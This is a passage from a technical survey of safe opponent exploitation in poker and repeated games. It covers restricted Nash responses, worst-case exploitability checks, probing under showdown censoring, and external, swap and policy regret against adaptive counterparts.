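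If the model predicts rock in rock-paper-scissors and p is 0.5, the restricted Nash response plays paper with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 1/3. It earns 2/3 of a point on average if the model is right, and its exploitability is 1/3. An agent that flips a coin each round to choose between paper and the uniform strategy does worse on both measures. It earns 1/2 of a point on average if the model is right, and its exploitability is 1/2.

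Like Hedge in the rock-paper-scissors tournament, the coin-flipping agent is at a disadvantage because it can only mix two fixed strategies. The restricted response can drop scissors, which loses to the predicted rock, and keep some rock, which beats the scissors that an opponent could play against paper.

The gap is often much wider in poker. When an opponent is close to equilibrium, many of the agent's actions earn almost the same amount against it. A full best response always picks the highest-earning action, however small the difference, which can produce a very lopsided strategy. Li and Huang found that in one small poker game, the best response to the mildest opponent they plotted had an exploitability of 3.01 chips a hand. Against an opponent that called too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

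Johanson and colleagues also prove that a restricted response is the best available at its level of risk. Write w(σ) for the payoff of strategy σ against the model and e(σ) for its exploitability. In the modified game, the agent maximises

p × w(σ) + (1 − p) × (v − e(σ)).

A strategy that earned more against the model without being more exploitable would score higher on this sum, so the agent would have chosen it instead. But the agent can't set the exploitability directly. It sets p, and finds out how exploitable the resulting strategy is only after solving the game.

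Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em and chose p to keep exploitability near 100 units. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. The table shows results for four of the seven opponents they modelled, but the averages cover all seven and a near-equilibrium program.

| Modelled opponent | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
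|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, about the same as the restricted responses. But it won only 93 from A60, while the restricted response won 582. A60 was a very weak program, yet it beat every best response designed for a different opponent.

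These results typically relied on 5 million observed hands per model. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent both more exploitable and less profitable. For situations that had not come up in the observed games, the model's predictions were guesses, and the agent played to exploit those guesses.

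One solution is to set the agent's confidence in its model of the opponent separately for each decision. Where the agent has no observations, it assumes the worst possible opponent. In one version, confidence then rises steadily until the agent has ten observations. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the resulting strategies gained little, but they became only slightly more exploitable in most settings.

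### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang use this decision-by-decision form in a program that learns during play. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at six checkpoints in an 800-hand match, the first after 40 hands. At each checkpoint it goes through four steps.

1. **Look for deviations.** The program groups similar decisions, such as those made with the same card when facing a raise, and counts how often the opponent takes each action. Around each frequency it places a *confidence sequence*, a range that it updates as data arrive and that should contain the true frequency at every point in the match. The program acts on a deviation only when the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It splits a 5% error allowance across the 30 frequencies it watches.
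2. **Build a cautious model.** For each confirmed deviation, the program assumes the smallest deviation within the range. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time, and the range for this opponent runs from 45% to 75%. The model then uses 45%. Where the program has confirmed nothing, it assumes equilibrium play.
3. **Solve for a response.** The program computes a restricted response to this model, starting from its current value of p. It can move up by at most two steps at each checkpoint, through the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
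4. **Check the worst case.** Before playing a new strategy, the program computes how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If the exploitability exceeds the limit, the program discards the strategy and keeps or returns to one that passes.

The worst-case check uses only the rules of the game and the strategy the agent is about to play, not the opponent model. If the check finds an exploitability of B, then in a zero-sum game the agent's expected payoff per hand is at least v − B against every opponent, including one that knows the strategy and has deliberately misled the model. A wrong model can lead the agent to choose an unprofitable strategy, but the agent's expected payoff still can't fall below that bound.

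Like Li and Huang's method, Safe Policy Selection limits exploitability without assuming the model is correct. Li and Huang therefore overstate their break with earlier methods when they say that those methods' guarantees weaken if the model is wrong. Their method's practical advantage is that it enforces a chosen limit on restricted responses in games where searching the whole safe set would be slow. The check takes about 3 milliseconds in their main test game, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the response.

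The guarantee requires the agent to play exactly the strategy it checked and to have an accurate value for the game. Li and Huang use a computed approximation of that value, and any error in it adds to the possible loss.

### Results in Leduc poker

The main test game was Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards, one private card for each player and two rounds of betting. Each player antes one chip. Li and Huang set the loss limit at 0.15 chips a hand and ran ten 800-hand matches against each of 24 opponents. Twelve opponents played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve made small errors at every decision.

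They compared their method with several alternatives. One, a yes-or-no gate, played the equilibrium strategy, tested a suspected weakness in about one hand in ten, and switched to a full best response only if the tests made money. Another, a mixture, played a best response to the cautious model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. The gains below are in chips per hand above equilibrium play, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

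| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | not checked |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

With the limit, the agent gained about 8% less than the simple mixture, but its worst-case loss was more than 13 times smaller. Much of that benefit came from the restricted response itself, since a fixed p of 0.5 gave a similar result and happened to stay within the limit. A fixed p does not guarantee that, however. In a smaller test with six opponents, p = 0.7 produced a strategy with exploitability 0.248.

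The agent still earned only 18% of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge, mostly from obvious blunders. The version with p fixed at 0.5, which used the same evidence, gained 0.370 chips a hand against opponents who made isolated blunders and 0.017 against those who made small, widespread errors. The gate did worse because it kept losing chips on inconclusive tests, and it lost money overall to three opponents.

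Li and Huang also tested the agent against opponents that adapted to it. One feigned weakness and then punished the agent, which lost 0.009 chips a hand, or about 7 chips in 800 hands, compared with 1,000 chips without the limit. Another computed a new best response whenever the agent changed strategy. Against it, the agent's expected loss in the worst hand was 0.0633 chips, exactly the exploitability that the check had calculated.

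Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents across three games and found that the expected loss never exceeded the calculated worst case by more than a small numerical error. Because the bound follows directly from the zero-sum payoffs, this audit mainly confirms that the program worked as intended.

### Limits for games too large to check

The worst-case check needs a calculation over the entire game, which is impractical in full Texas hold'em. The starting strategy can also exceed the loss limit before the agent has adapted at all, for example if its exploitability is 0.25 chips a hand and the limit is 0.15.

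Adaptation safety avoids this problem by using the starting strategy's own exploitability as the limit. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* gives an example in rock-paper-scissors. An agent starts by playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, it loses an average of 0.25 points a round. If it switches to playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, it wins an average of 0.25. Both strategies have an exploitability of 0.25, so the change is adaptation-safe.

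The paper's method, OX-Search, recalculates the agent's strategy for the rest of a hand as play proceeds. For every set of cards the opponent might hold, the new strategy must leave the opponent's best possible payoff no higher than before, so the opponent can't gain by steering more hands into the recalculated part of the game. In Leduc and in a larger poker game, OX-Search was less exploitable than the starting strategy, even when the model was inaccurate.

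An earlier paper, *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* by Liu, Wu and colleagues, offers weaker protection. Its agent maximises a weighted combination of profit and safety. The bound on exploitability loosens as the agent's estimate of the opponent's likely cards moves away from what equilibrium play would imply, and beyond a certain point it no longer applies. A bad model can therefore reduce safety as well as profit. The method's exploitability still rose much less than that of restricted responses recalculated during play. With a slightly inaccurate model, raising the weight on exploitation from 0 to 0.7 increased the method's exploitability by about 43%, while that of the restricted responses more than quadrupled.

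The case for adaptation safety is convincing when the agent has no better starting strategy, because requiring equilibrium-level safety would then rule out even the strategy it would play if it never adapted. The case does not apply to games where a safe strategy is easy to find, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent can defect.

Two equally exploitable strategies can also differ in how dangerous they are in practice. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent was originally weak to scissors, and after adapting it is weak to paper. An opponent that never discovered the original weakness could create the new one by playing scissors for a while, then exploit it by switching to paper. It would win no more than 0.25 points a round, but it might otherwise have won nothing.

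### When the evidence does not arrive

Small errors in an opponent's play take a long time to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that an opponent who takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% must face the relevant kind of decision about 1,000 times before the difference is clear, but a match of 800 hands supplied only 40 to 155 observations for each group of decisions.

A test of longer matches used a version of the detector that works better with large samples. Of the 12 opponents with small, widespread errors, the agent acted on 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. With the detector from the main comparison, it acted on 2 after 800 hands. In the 5,000-hand matches, the agent still lost about 0.002 chips a hand overall to two of the seven opponents it acted on.

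In a version of Leduc with ten cards instead of six, the agent acted on 0, 1 and 4 of 12 such opponents over the same three match lengths. At 5,000 hands it gained an average of 0.007 chips a hand, while an agent with perfect knowledge would have gained 0.38.

Large errors can be just as hard to find if they are rare. Li and Huang designed 12 opponents that make isolated blunders in the ten-card game, and a screening rule fixed in advance admitted three whose blunders very rarely came up. An agent that knew about these blunders could have won at least 1.30 chips a hand. Their program won nothing in 800 hands because it never saw enough of the relevant decisions. Li and Huang expect longer matches to ease the problem, but report longer runs only for the opponents with widespread errors.

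The agent risks almost nothing while it waits, since it keeps playing its equilibrium strategy, but it gives up the chance to profit. The match may end before it has enough evidence, and equilibrium play may rarely lead to the decisions that would reveal the opponent's weakness.

### Probing when folded hands stay hidden

Longer matches don't help if the agent never sees the information it needs. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) studies this problem in poker, where players reveal their cards only if the hand reaches a showdown.

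Suppose an opponent faces a bet in 2,000 hands, 1,000 with a strong hand and 1,000 with a weak one. One kind of opponent folds 200 strong hands and 800 weak ones, while another folds 500 of each. Both fold 1,000 times, so their visible actions look the same, although the best response to each may be different. An agent that looked only at showdowns would get a worse answer, a fold rate of zero for both strong and weak hands, because the opponent did not fold any hand that reached a showdown. More showdowns would make the agent more confident in this wrong estimate.

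The agent can recover the missing information by taking every hand the opponent doesn't fold to a showdown. If it then sees 800 strong hands and 200 weak ones, it can subtract these from the 1,000 of each to work out what the opponent folded. To reach a showdown, the agent may have to check or call with a hand it would normally fold, which can cost money. In Johanson and Bowling's experiments, a separate program that never folded collected the data, with no limit on its losses. Guo instead requires every such *probe* to stay within a per-round loss limit, so the agent's worst-case expected payoff never falls more than a set amount below the starting strategy's guarantee.

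Guo calls the greatest extent to which a safe strategy can steer play towards a chosen decision its *safe observation capacity*. A higher loss limit never reduces this capacity and often increases it, although each further increase helps no more than the last. Under Guo's conditions, which include a fixed opponent, the number of hands needed is roughly proportional to

1 / (capacity × c × h²),

where c reflects how often the opponent's own choices lead it to the decision and past it without folding, and h is the margin of error the agent will accept. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many hands.

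If the starting strategy never reaches the decision, capacity initially grows in proportion to the loss limit. Halving the limit then doubles the number of hands needed, so the agent must risk the same total loss. For example, if a limit of 0.1 chips per hand requires 10,000 hands, a limit of 0.05 requires 20,000, and the total permitted loss is 1,000 chips in both cases.

Guo tested the method on a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of Texas hold'em. The agent had a million hands and a loss limit of 0.5 chips a hand. When using targeted probes, it spent 200,000 hands looking for unusual public behaviour and 800,000 probing the decisions that looked suspicious. The table shows its *certified gain*, the amount above the starting strategy's worst-case value that it could guarantee against any opponent consistent with the data, with the actual gain in parentheses.

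| Opponent's error | Public actions only | Random probes | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too often in the last round | 0.485 (0.688) | 0.588 (0.765) | 0.692 (0.810) |
| Folds too often in the round before | 0.045 (0.080) | 0.071 (0.138) | 0.093 (0.126) |
| Calling error visible at showdown | 0.232 (0.310) | 0.294 (0.397) | 0.297 (0.377) |

Probing worked better than relying on public actions alone in every case. Targeting the probes helped most with excessive folding in the last round, where the actual gain came close to the 0.828 available within the loss limit. For the other two errors, random probes produced a slightly higher actual gain than targeted ones, but the agent could guarantee less of it in advance.

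A separate test used an opponent whose public actions matched equilibrium play but that folded the wrong hands. No amount of public data let the agent guarantee more than its starting value of −0.065 chips a hand. The agent had nothing suspicious to target, so it ran a fixed set of probes instead. After a million hands, it had detected the opponent in all 30 runs and could guarantee 0.655 chips a hand on average. It raised no false alarms in 30 runs against an equilibrium player.

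The loss limit in these tests holds against any opponent, but the agent's conclusions from its probes depend on the opponent not changing. An opponent that recognised a probe could fold the right hands until the probing stopped. The agent would then stay within its limit but collect misleading evidence.

### What a small limit permits over many rounds

With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent can lose 120 chips, or 120 antes, over 800 hands. At the average gain that Li and Huang report, it would need about 574 hands to win that back. Over the 5,000 hands in which it acted on 7 of 12 opponents, the same limit permits a loss of 750 chips. Guo's limit of 0.5 permits a loss of 500,000 chips over a million hands.

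Li and Huang's agent stayed far below its loss limit in their tests. It played close to equilibrium until it had evidence, and the strategies it used against their adaptive opponents in six-card Leduc had an exploitability of at most 0.069. But the guarantee allows larger losses. An agent that can lose only 10 chips in 800 hands would have to set its limit at 0.0125 chips a hand, and lower still for a longer match.

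A changing limit would avoid this. The worst-case check works with any limit, so before each hand the agent could replace the fixed 0.15 with the balance from Safe Policy Selection or its running total of gifts. Those methods would then bound the total loss more tightly. But hidden cards would complicate the accounting, and an agent that relied only on gifts could not risk a loss on a probe until its opponent had made a mistake that the agent could measure.

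## What do no-regret guarantees promise against a counterpart that reacts?

No-regret learning caps the agent's external regret, and it needs no model of the counterpart to do so. If the counterpart plays b₁, …, bₙ and the agent uses the mixed strategies σ₁, …, σₙ, then

external regret = max over a of [u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, bₙ)] − [u(σ₁, b₁) + … + u(σₙ, bₙ)].

In *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu and Zhao (2020) call an algorithm no-regret if this shortfall grows more slowly than n against every possible sequence of moves, so that the average shortfall shrinks to zero.

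### Hedge and its square-root bound

Hedge, also known as Multiplicative Weights, starts by giving every action a weight of 1. After each round it multiplies each action's weight by e^(ηr), where r is what the action would have earned in that round and η is a learning rate. The agent must therefore find out after each round what every action would have earned. Hedge plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. With two actions and η = 0.0745, a lead of 10 points in total earnings makes the better action about twice as likely as the other, and a lead of 50 points makes it about 41 times as likely.

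The bound on Hedge's regret comes from tracking the total weight. Suppose there are K actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The total weight starts at K. In a round where Hedge's expected payoff is p, the total grows by a factor of at most e^(ηp + η²/8), by a standard inequality of Hoeffding's. After n rounds it is at most K × e^(ηH + nη²/8), where H is Hedge's expected total payoff. The best action's weight alone is e^(ηB), where B is that action's total payoff, and it cannot exceed the total weight. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

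B − H ≤ ln K / η + ηn / 8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to leave a bad action, while a high one makes the second term large because Hedge responds too strongly to recent rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln K / n) minimizes the sum of the two terms and gives a regret of at most √(n ln K / 2).

For 1,000 rounds, two actions and payoffs that span 1 point, Hedge's regret bound is 18.6 points. Rock-paper-scissors payoffs run from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound to 37.2. Suppose the agent's two options are to follow an opponent model and to play at random, as in McCracken and Bowling's tournament. Random play earns 0 on average, so Hedge's expected loss is at most 37.2 points against any opponent. Safe Policy Selection caps the same loss at about 7.5 points. Over a million rounds, the caps are 1,177 points for Hedge and 14.4 for Safe Policy Selection. Hedge's cap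 is looser, but over 1,000 rounds Hedge also stays within 37.2 points of whatever the model would have won on its own.

*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies zero-sum games in which a learner from the family that includes Hedge faces an opponent that knows its algorithm. The opponent can force regret of the same order as the upper bound, although the constants depend on the game. A tighter proof therefore could not remove the square root for these learners.

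### From low regret to the security value

An agent with no external regret earns at least the security value v on average in the long run. A maximin strategy earns at least v in expectation in every round, so its total over n rounds is at least nv. That total is a weighted average of the totals of the fixed actions, so the best fixed action must also have earned at least nv. The agent trails the best fixed action by no more than its regret, and therefore

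agent's total ≥ nv − regret.

Dividing by n gives an average of at least v minus a term that shrinks to zero. The proof uses only the moves the counterpart actually made, so it holds whether the counterpart chose them in advance or in reaction to the agent. The proof also holds in games that are not zero-sum.

The shortfall can be large in a short interaction. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 5, Hedge's bound for 1,000 rounds is 93 points. Against a counterpart that always defects, Hedge would cooperate in about 47 rounds before largely stopping, and would lose a point each time. Safe Policy Selection's cap of 7.5 points also applies to this game.

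### Why low regret rules out cooperation

Liu and colleagues use the same prisoner's dilemma with every payoff divided by five, so mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1. If the counterpart's move is held fixed, the agent gets 0.4 more by defecting than by cooperating when the counterpart cooperates, and 0.2 more when it defects. Every round of cooperation therefore adds at least 0.2 to the agent's regret. An agent whose regret is at most 18.6 can cooperate in at most 93 of 1,000 rounds on average, whoever its counterpart is.

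Two no-regret learners end up defecting and earn about 0.2 a round each. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.6 a round but have a regret of 0.4 a round relative to always defecting, or 400 points over 1,000 rounds.

The prisoner's dilemma is one case of a general result. Xu and Zhao explain that when all players have no external regret, the record of their joint play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are patterns of joint play in which nobody would gain by switching to one fixed action while the others kept playing as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such pattern is mutual defection. Low external regret therefore protects the agent fully from a defector in the long run, but an agent that always requires it can never establish lasting cooperation in this game.

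### Steering a learner that has no regret

When the agent has more than two actions, a counterpart can sometimes take advantage of it even while the agent's external regret stays low. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the counterpart's earnings with its *Stackelberg value*, which is what it could earn in a single round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the agent choose a best response.

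A counterpart can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner by playing close to its Stackelberg strategy throughout while the agent learns to respond. The proof assumes that none of the agent's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mix of its other actions always does at least as well. It also assumes a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the counterpart gets less than its Stackelberg value.

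Deng and colleagues then show that a counterpart can earn more than the Stackelberg value from a *mean-based* learner, one that almost always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Hedge is mean-based. Their example is the game below, with 0.1 in place of a payoff that they let shrink towards zero. Each cell lists the counterpart's payoff first.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
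|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Counterpart plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The counterpart would like to play Bottom while the agent plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom with a probability above one half, the agent's best response is Middle, and the counterpart gets −2. If it announces a probability of one half or less, it can't earn more than 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

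Against a learner, the counterpart can instead play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The next table shows what each of the agent's actions would have earned in total.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always plays the leading action, starting with Left, plays Left for 550 rounds and Right for the remaining 450. The counterpart earns 900 points. The agent gains 50 points, then loses them and finishes with 0. The best fixed action also earned 0, so the agent's external regret is 0. Yet the counterpart played only Bottom for the last 450 rounds, and Middle would have earned the agent a point in each of them. The agent never played Middle because its cumulative score was still far behind after the first half.

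The agent's security value in this game is also 0, so the security guarantee held. The counterpart took the surplus above that value, which in some settings is nearly everything the agent cares about. *No Coin Left Behind* describes earlier work on auctions in which a seller exploits a no-regret buyer to extract almost the entire social surplus. A buyer that can decline to buy has a security value of 0, so it can meet its guarantee while gaining almost nothing.

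Finding the best way to steer a learner may be impractical. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), computing near-optimal play against Hedge is hard in general-sum games, even if the counterpart may use mixed strategies. This difficulty gives the agent only weak protection, because a plan can be profitable without being near-optimal, and the plan above has only two steps. Uncertainty about when the interaction will end can help the agent more directly. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) describes a study by Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues in which such uncertainty can reduce the steering party's advantage in repeated contracts.

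### Swap regret

The agent in the example would have noticed its mistake if it had asked how well Right did in the rounds when it played Right. *Swap regret* measures this. It compares the agent with a copy of itself that replaces each action with a chosen substitute wherever it occurs:

swap regret = max over π of the sum over rounds of [u(π(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ is the agent's action in round t and π assigns a substitute to every action. External regret allows only rules that give all actions the same substitute. In the steering example, replacing Right with Middle gains 450 points, so the swap regret is 450 although the external regret is 0.

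Deng and colleagues prove that if the agent's swap regret grows more slowly than n, the counterpart can't earn more per round than its Stackelberg value in the long run. Low swap regret means that each action the agent used was close to a best response to the counterpart's average play in the rounds where the agent used it. In those rounds, the counterpart did no better than if it had announced its average play in advance, and by definition that earns at most the Stackelberg value.

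Low external regret is enough to prevent this kind of steering when the agent has only two actions, such as cooperating and defecting. There are only three ways the agent could have replaced its actions: always playing the first, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. Low external regret means that neither of the first two changes would have gained much. The gain from the exchange is the sum of those two gains, so it can't be large either.

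In 2005, Blum and Mansour found a method that turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so an agent can get this stronger protection from existing algorithms. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which a counterpart can exceed its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to n, though the game may need many actions.

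Later work has found limits to this protection. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the counterpart's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and that games with private information or several moves in sequence require stronger conditions. Budgets cause a different problem, which matters for algorithms that bid in advertising auctions. Without budgets, an agent can get both low regret and protection from manipulation by responding to *calibrated* forecasts, whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that with budgets, calibration still prevents manipulation but no longer yields low regret.

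Minimizing swap regret doesn't restore cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Swap regret still holds the counterpart's moves fixed, so replacing cooperation with defection always looks like an improvement.

### Counting the counterpart's reaction

An agent can have low external regret without playing well, because external regret ignores how the counterpart would have reacted to other actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an action that makes the counterpart punish every next move. An agent that keeps repeating this action earns little, but any other action would have earned just as little in the same round, so the agent's regret stops growing.

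Their remedy is policy regret. Write U(a₁, …, aₙ) for the agent's total payoff when the counterpart reacts to that sequence of actions. Then

policy regret = max over a of U(a, a, …, a) − expected U(a₁, …, aₙ).

This version compares the agent only with constant actions. No algorithm can keep it low against every counterpart with unlimited memory, since such a counterpart can let the agent's first move settle all later payoffs. If the counterpart remembers only the agent's last m moves, however, the agent can use a simple method called blocking:

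1. Divide the n rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each block, draw an action from an ordinary no-regret algorithm and play it for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average payoff, as if the block had been a single round.

Against a tit-for-tat player, an algorithm that learns to defect when it chooses an action every round can learn to cooperate when it chooses one action for each block of seven rounds. In an example with payoffs from 0 to 1, cooperating after a cooperative block earns 0.6 a round, while defecting earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in the other six, an average of 0.31. After a block of defection, cooperating earns 0 in the first round and 0.6 in the other six, an average of 0.51, while defecting again earns 0.2 a round. Cooperating therefore earns more whichever action the agent chose in the previous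 block.

The bound on policy regret has three parts. If the underlying algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its regret over n/τ blocks is R(n/τ) in block averages, or τR(n/τ) in points. In the first m rounds of each block the counterpart is still reacting to the previous block, which can distort the comparison by up to m points per block, or mn/τ in total. An unfinished block at the end adds at most τ. Together,

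policy regret ≤ τR(n/τ) + mn/τ + τ.

For an algorithm with R(J) = C√J, the first part equals C√(nτ). Longer blocks increase this part because the agent makes fewer decisions, but they reduce the second part. Setting τ = n^(1/3) gives (C + m) × n^(2/3) + n^(1/3), so the bound grows as n^(2/3). This rate can't be improved in general for an agent that sees only the payoff of the action it played. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora and colleagues credit Dekel and colleagues (2014) with the matching lower bound.

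For n = 1,000, n^(2/3) is 100, compared with about 32 for √n, but the bound is much larger than 100 because of its constants. An agent that sees only its own payoffs can use EXP3, a relative of Hedge whose regret is at most √(7JK ln K). With two actions, C is then about 3.1. Against a counterpart that remembers one move, the bound is lowest for blocks of seven rounds, where it is 261 + 143 + 7, or about 410 points. An agent that always defected against tit-for-tat would earn 201 points where constant cooperation earns 600, a policy regret of 399. At 1,000 rounds, the bound is therefore too weak to rule out an agent that never learns to cooperate. Over a million rounds, with blocks of 74, the bound is about 40,400 points, or 0.04 a round, which is a tenth of what an agent would lose by always defecting.

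Blocking can also remove the protection the agent had before. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent might always play the move that beats the agent's previous one. This opponent remembers only one round, so the policy-regret bound applies. But an agent that holds each action for seven rounds loses at least six of them, whereas random play would lose nothing on average. The agent's policy regret is still close to zero or negative, because any constant action would also have lost almost every round. Low policy regret against constant actions therefore does not guarantee the security value in games where safety depends on being unpredictable.

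The prisoner's dilemma is less dangerous in this respect, since defecting is safe even if the counterpart can predict it. Even so, the 261-point term is more than the 200 points that constant defection guarantees over 1,000 rounds, so the bound does not rule out the agent cooperating with a defector in every round.

### When external and policy regret conflict

Against tit-for-tat, an agent cannot keep both its external regret and its policy regret low. External regret grows by about 0.4 a round if the agent almost always cooperates, and policy regret grows at about the same rate if it almost always defects.

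*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* illustrates the conflict with a different rule. If the agent's last two actions were the same, repeating the action earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. If the last two differed, every action earns 0. An agent that never switches earns 1/2 a round, but its external regret grows by 1/2 a round because the other action would have earned 1 each time. An agent that alternates between two actions has almost no external regret, because every action earns 0 after a switch. Its policy regret still grows by 1/2 a round, because it would have earned that much by never switching.

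As worded in the paper's main text, this example doesn't establish the conflict, because an agent can avoid both kinds of regret by playing each action twice in turn. That agent earns 1 and 0 alternately, which also averages 1/2. The tit-for-tat example doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the conflict is real.

Arora and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use *stable* no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable, as Hedge and EXP3 are, if changing the counterpart's last few moves hardly changes what the algorithm does next. When both players use such algorithms, each player's policy regret stays low, as long as the comparison changes only that player's last few moves. But low policy regret means only that the agent made good use of how the counterpart reacts, not that it earned much. In the prisoner's dilemma, two Hedge learners have low policy regret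 while earning 0.2 a round, because a few rounds of cooperation would barely have changed the other's behaviour.

### Repeated policy regret

A constant action is a weak standard for an agent that could itself have played tit-for-tat. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the agent with alternatives that respond to the history of play and change over time. In terms of payoffs,

repeated policy regret = max over s of U(s₁, …, sₙ) − U(σ₁, …, σₙ),

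where each s or σ is now a full strategy that assigns probabilities to actions after every possible history. The counterpart's own strategies stay the same in both terms, but its moves may differ because it is responding to a different history.

Two tit-for-tat players do well by this standard. If one of them defects once and then cooperates, it earns 1 + 0 over two rounds instead of 0.6 + 0.6. If it keeps defecting, it earns 0.2 a round after the first round instead of 0.6. It can gain only by defecting in the last round, which earns it an extra 0.4. Each player's repeated policy regret is therefore 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts, while its external regret is 0.4 per round.

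The comparison has to exclude some alternatives, or no algorithm could keep the regret low. Suppose the agent guesses which side of a coin is up, and the counterpart always turns up the side that the agent is less likely to guess. The agent is wrong at least half the time, but an alternative that could change freely from round to round would be right every time. Liu and colleagues therefore allow only alternatives whose total change grows more slowly than n. An unchanging strategy with perfect memory could also be right every time, by counting the rounds and following a timetable of correct guesses. The alternatives must therefore have imperfect memory, and so must the counterpart, for a similar reason as with policy regret.

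Even under these limits, regret is hard to minimise, because a strategy's payoff depends on products of probabilities from many rounds. Liu and colleagues propose three algorithms. One relies on an *oracle*, a subroutine assumed to solve the optimisation problem, even though computing a solution may be impossible in practice.

Another approach uses a local version of regret, which considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time, and improves the strategy in small steps. Its guarantee requires the counterpart's memory to fade very quickly. With two players, this condition implies that no history can raise or lower the probability of any action by more than a factor of 8/7. The counterpart's chance of cooperating could then vary by at most 6.7 percentage points, for example from 46.7% to 53.3%. The guarantee does not cover tit-for-tat, whose chance of cooperating moves from 0% to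 100%.

The remaining algorithm treats the last few rounds as the state of a larger game and adjusts how often each state and action occur together. It works directly on repeated policy regret and allows the counterpart to react more strongly, as long as every player plays every action with at least some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player that sometimes acts at random would meet this condition. The counterpart must also change its strategy slowly, and the number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the average regret the agent will accept. Halving ε takes sixteen times as many rounds if the total change in strategies stays the same.

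Both practical algorithms use the counterpart's full strategy from past rounds, including how it would have responded to histories that never occurred. An agent that sees only the counterpart's moves lacks this information, which is a serious obstacle to using either algorithm with a stranger.

Liu and colleagues tested the local version in Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag together and catching a hare alone. Each gets 1 if both hunt the stag and 0.5 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner does so with probability above 2/3, so players who distrust each other can get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

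The experiment had 10,000 runs of 100,000 iterations each, starting from random strategies that remembered one, two or three rounds. The players reached the stag equilibrium more often when they minimised local regret. This is evidence that minimising local regret can help two willing partners cooperate, but both players used the same algorithm, and neither was trying to exploit the other.

### Faster rates with a fixed reaction rule

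An agent can learn faster if the counterpart always reacts the same way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games played in episodes of several moves, in which the agent sees only part of the situation. The counterpart chooses its strategy for each episode by applying a fixed rule to the agent's last m strategies. Over T episodes, the agent's policy regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even if the agent sees everything and the counterpart has no memory.

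The algorithm is a more flexible form of blocking. For each block, the agent chooses the strategy that would do best under the most favourable model still consistent with its data. The blocks last up to 2, then 4, then 8 episodes, and so on. After each change of strategy, the agent discards the data from the first m − 1 episodes, because the counterpart is still reacting to the old strategy. If the new data are inconsistent with the model, the agent ends the block early. Without that test, one badly chosen strategy could run for a fixed share of all the episodes.

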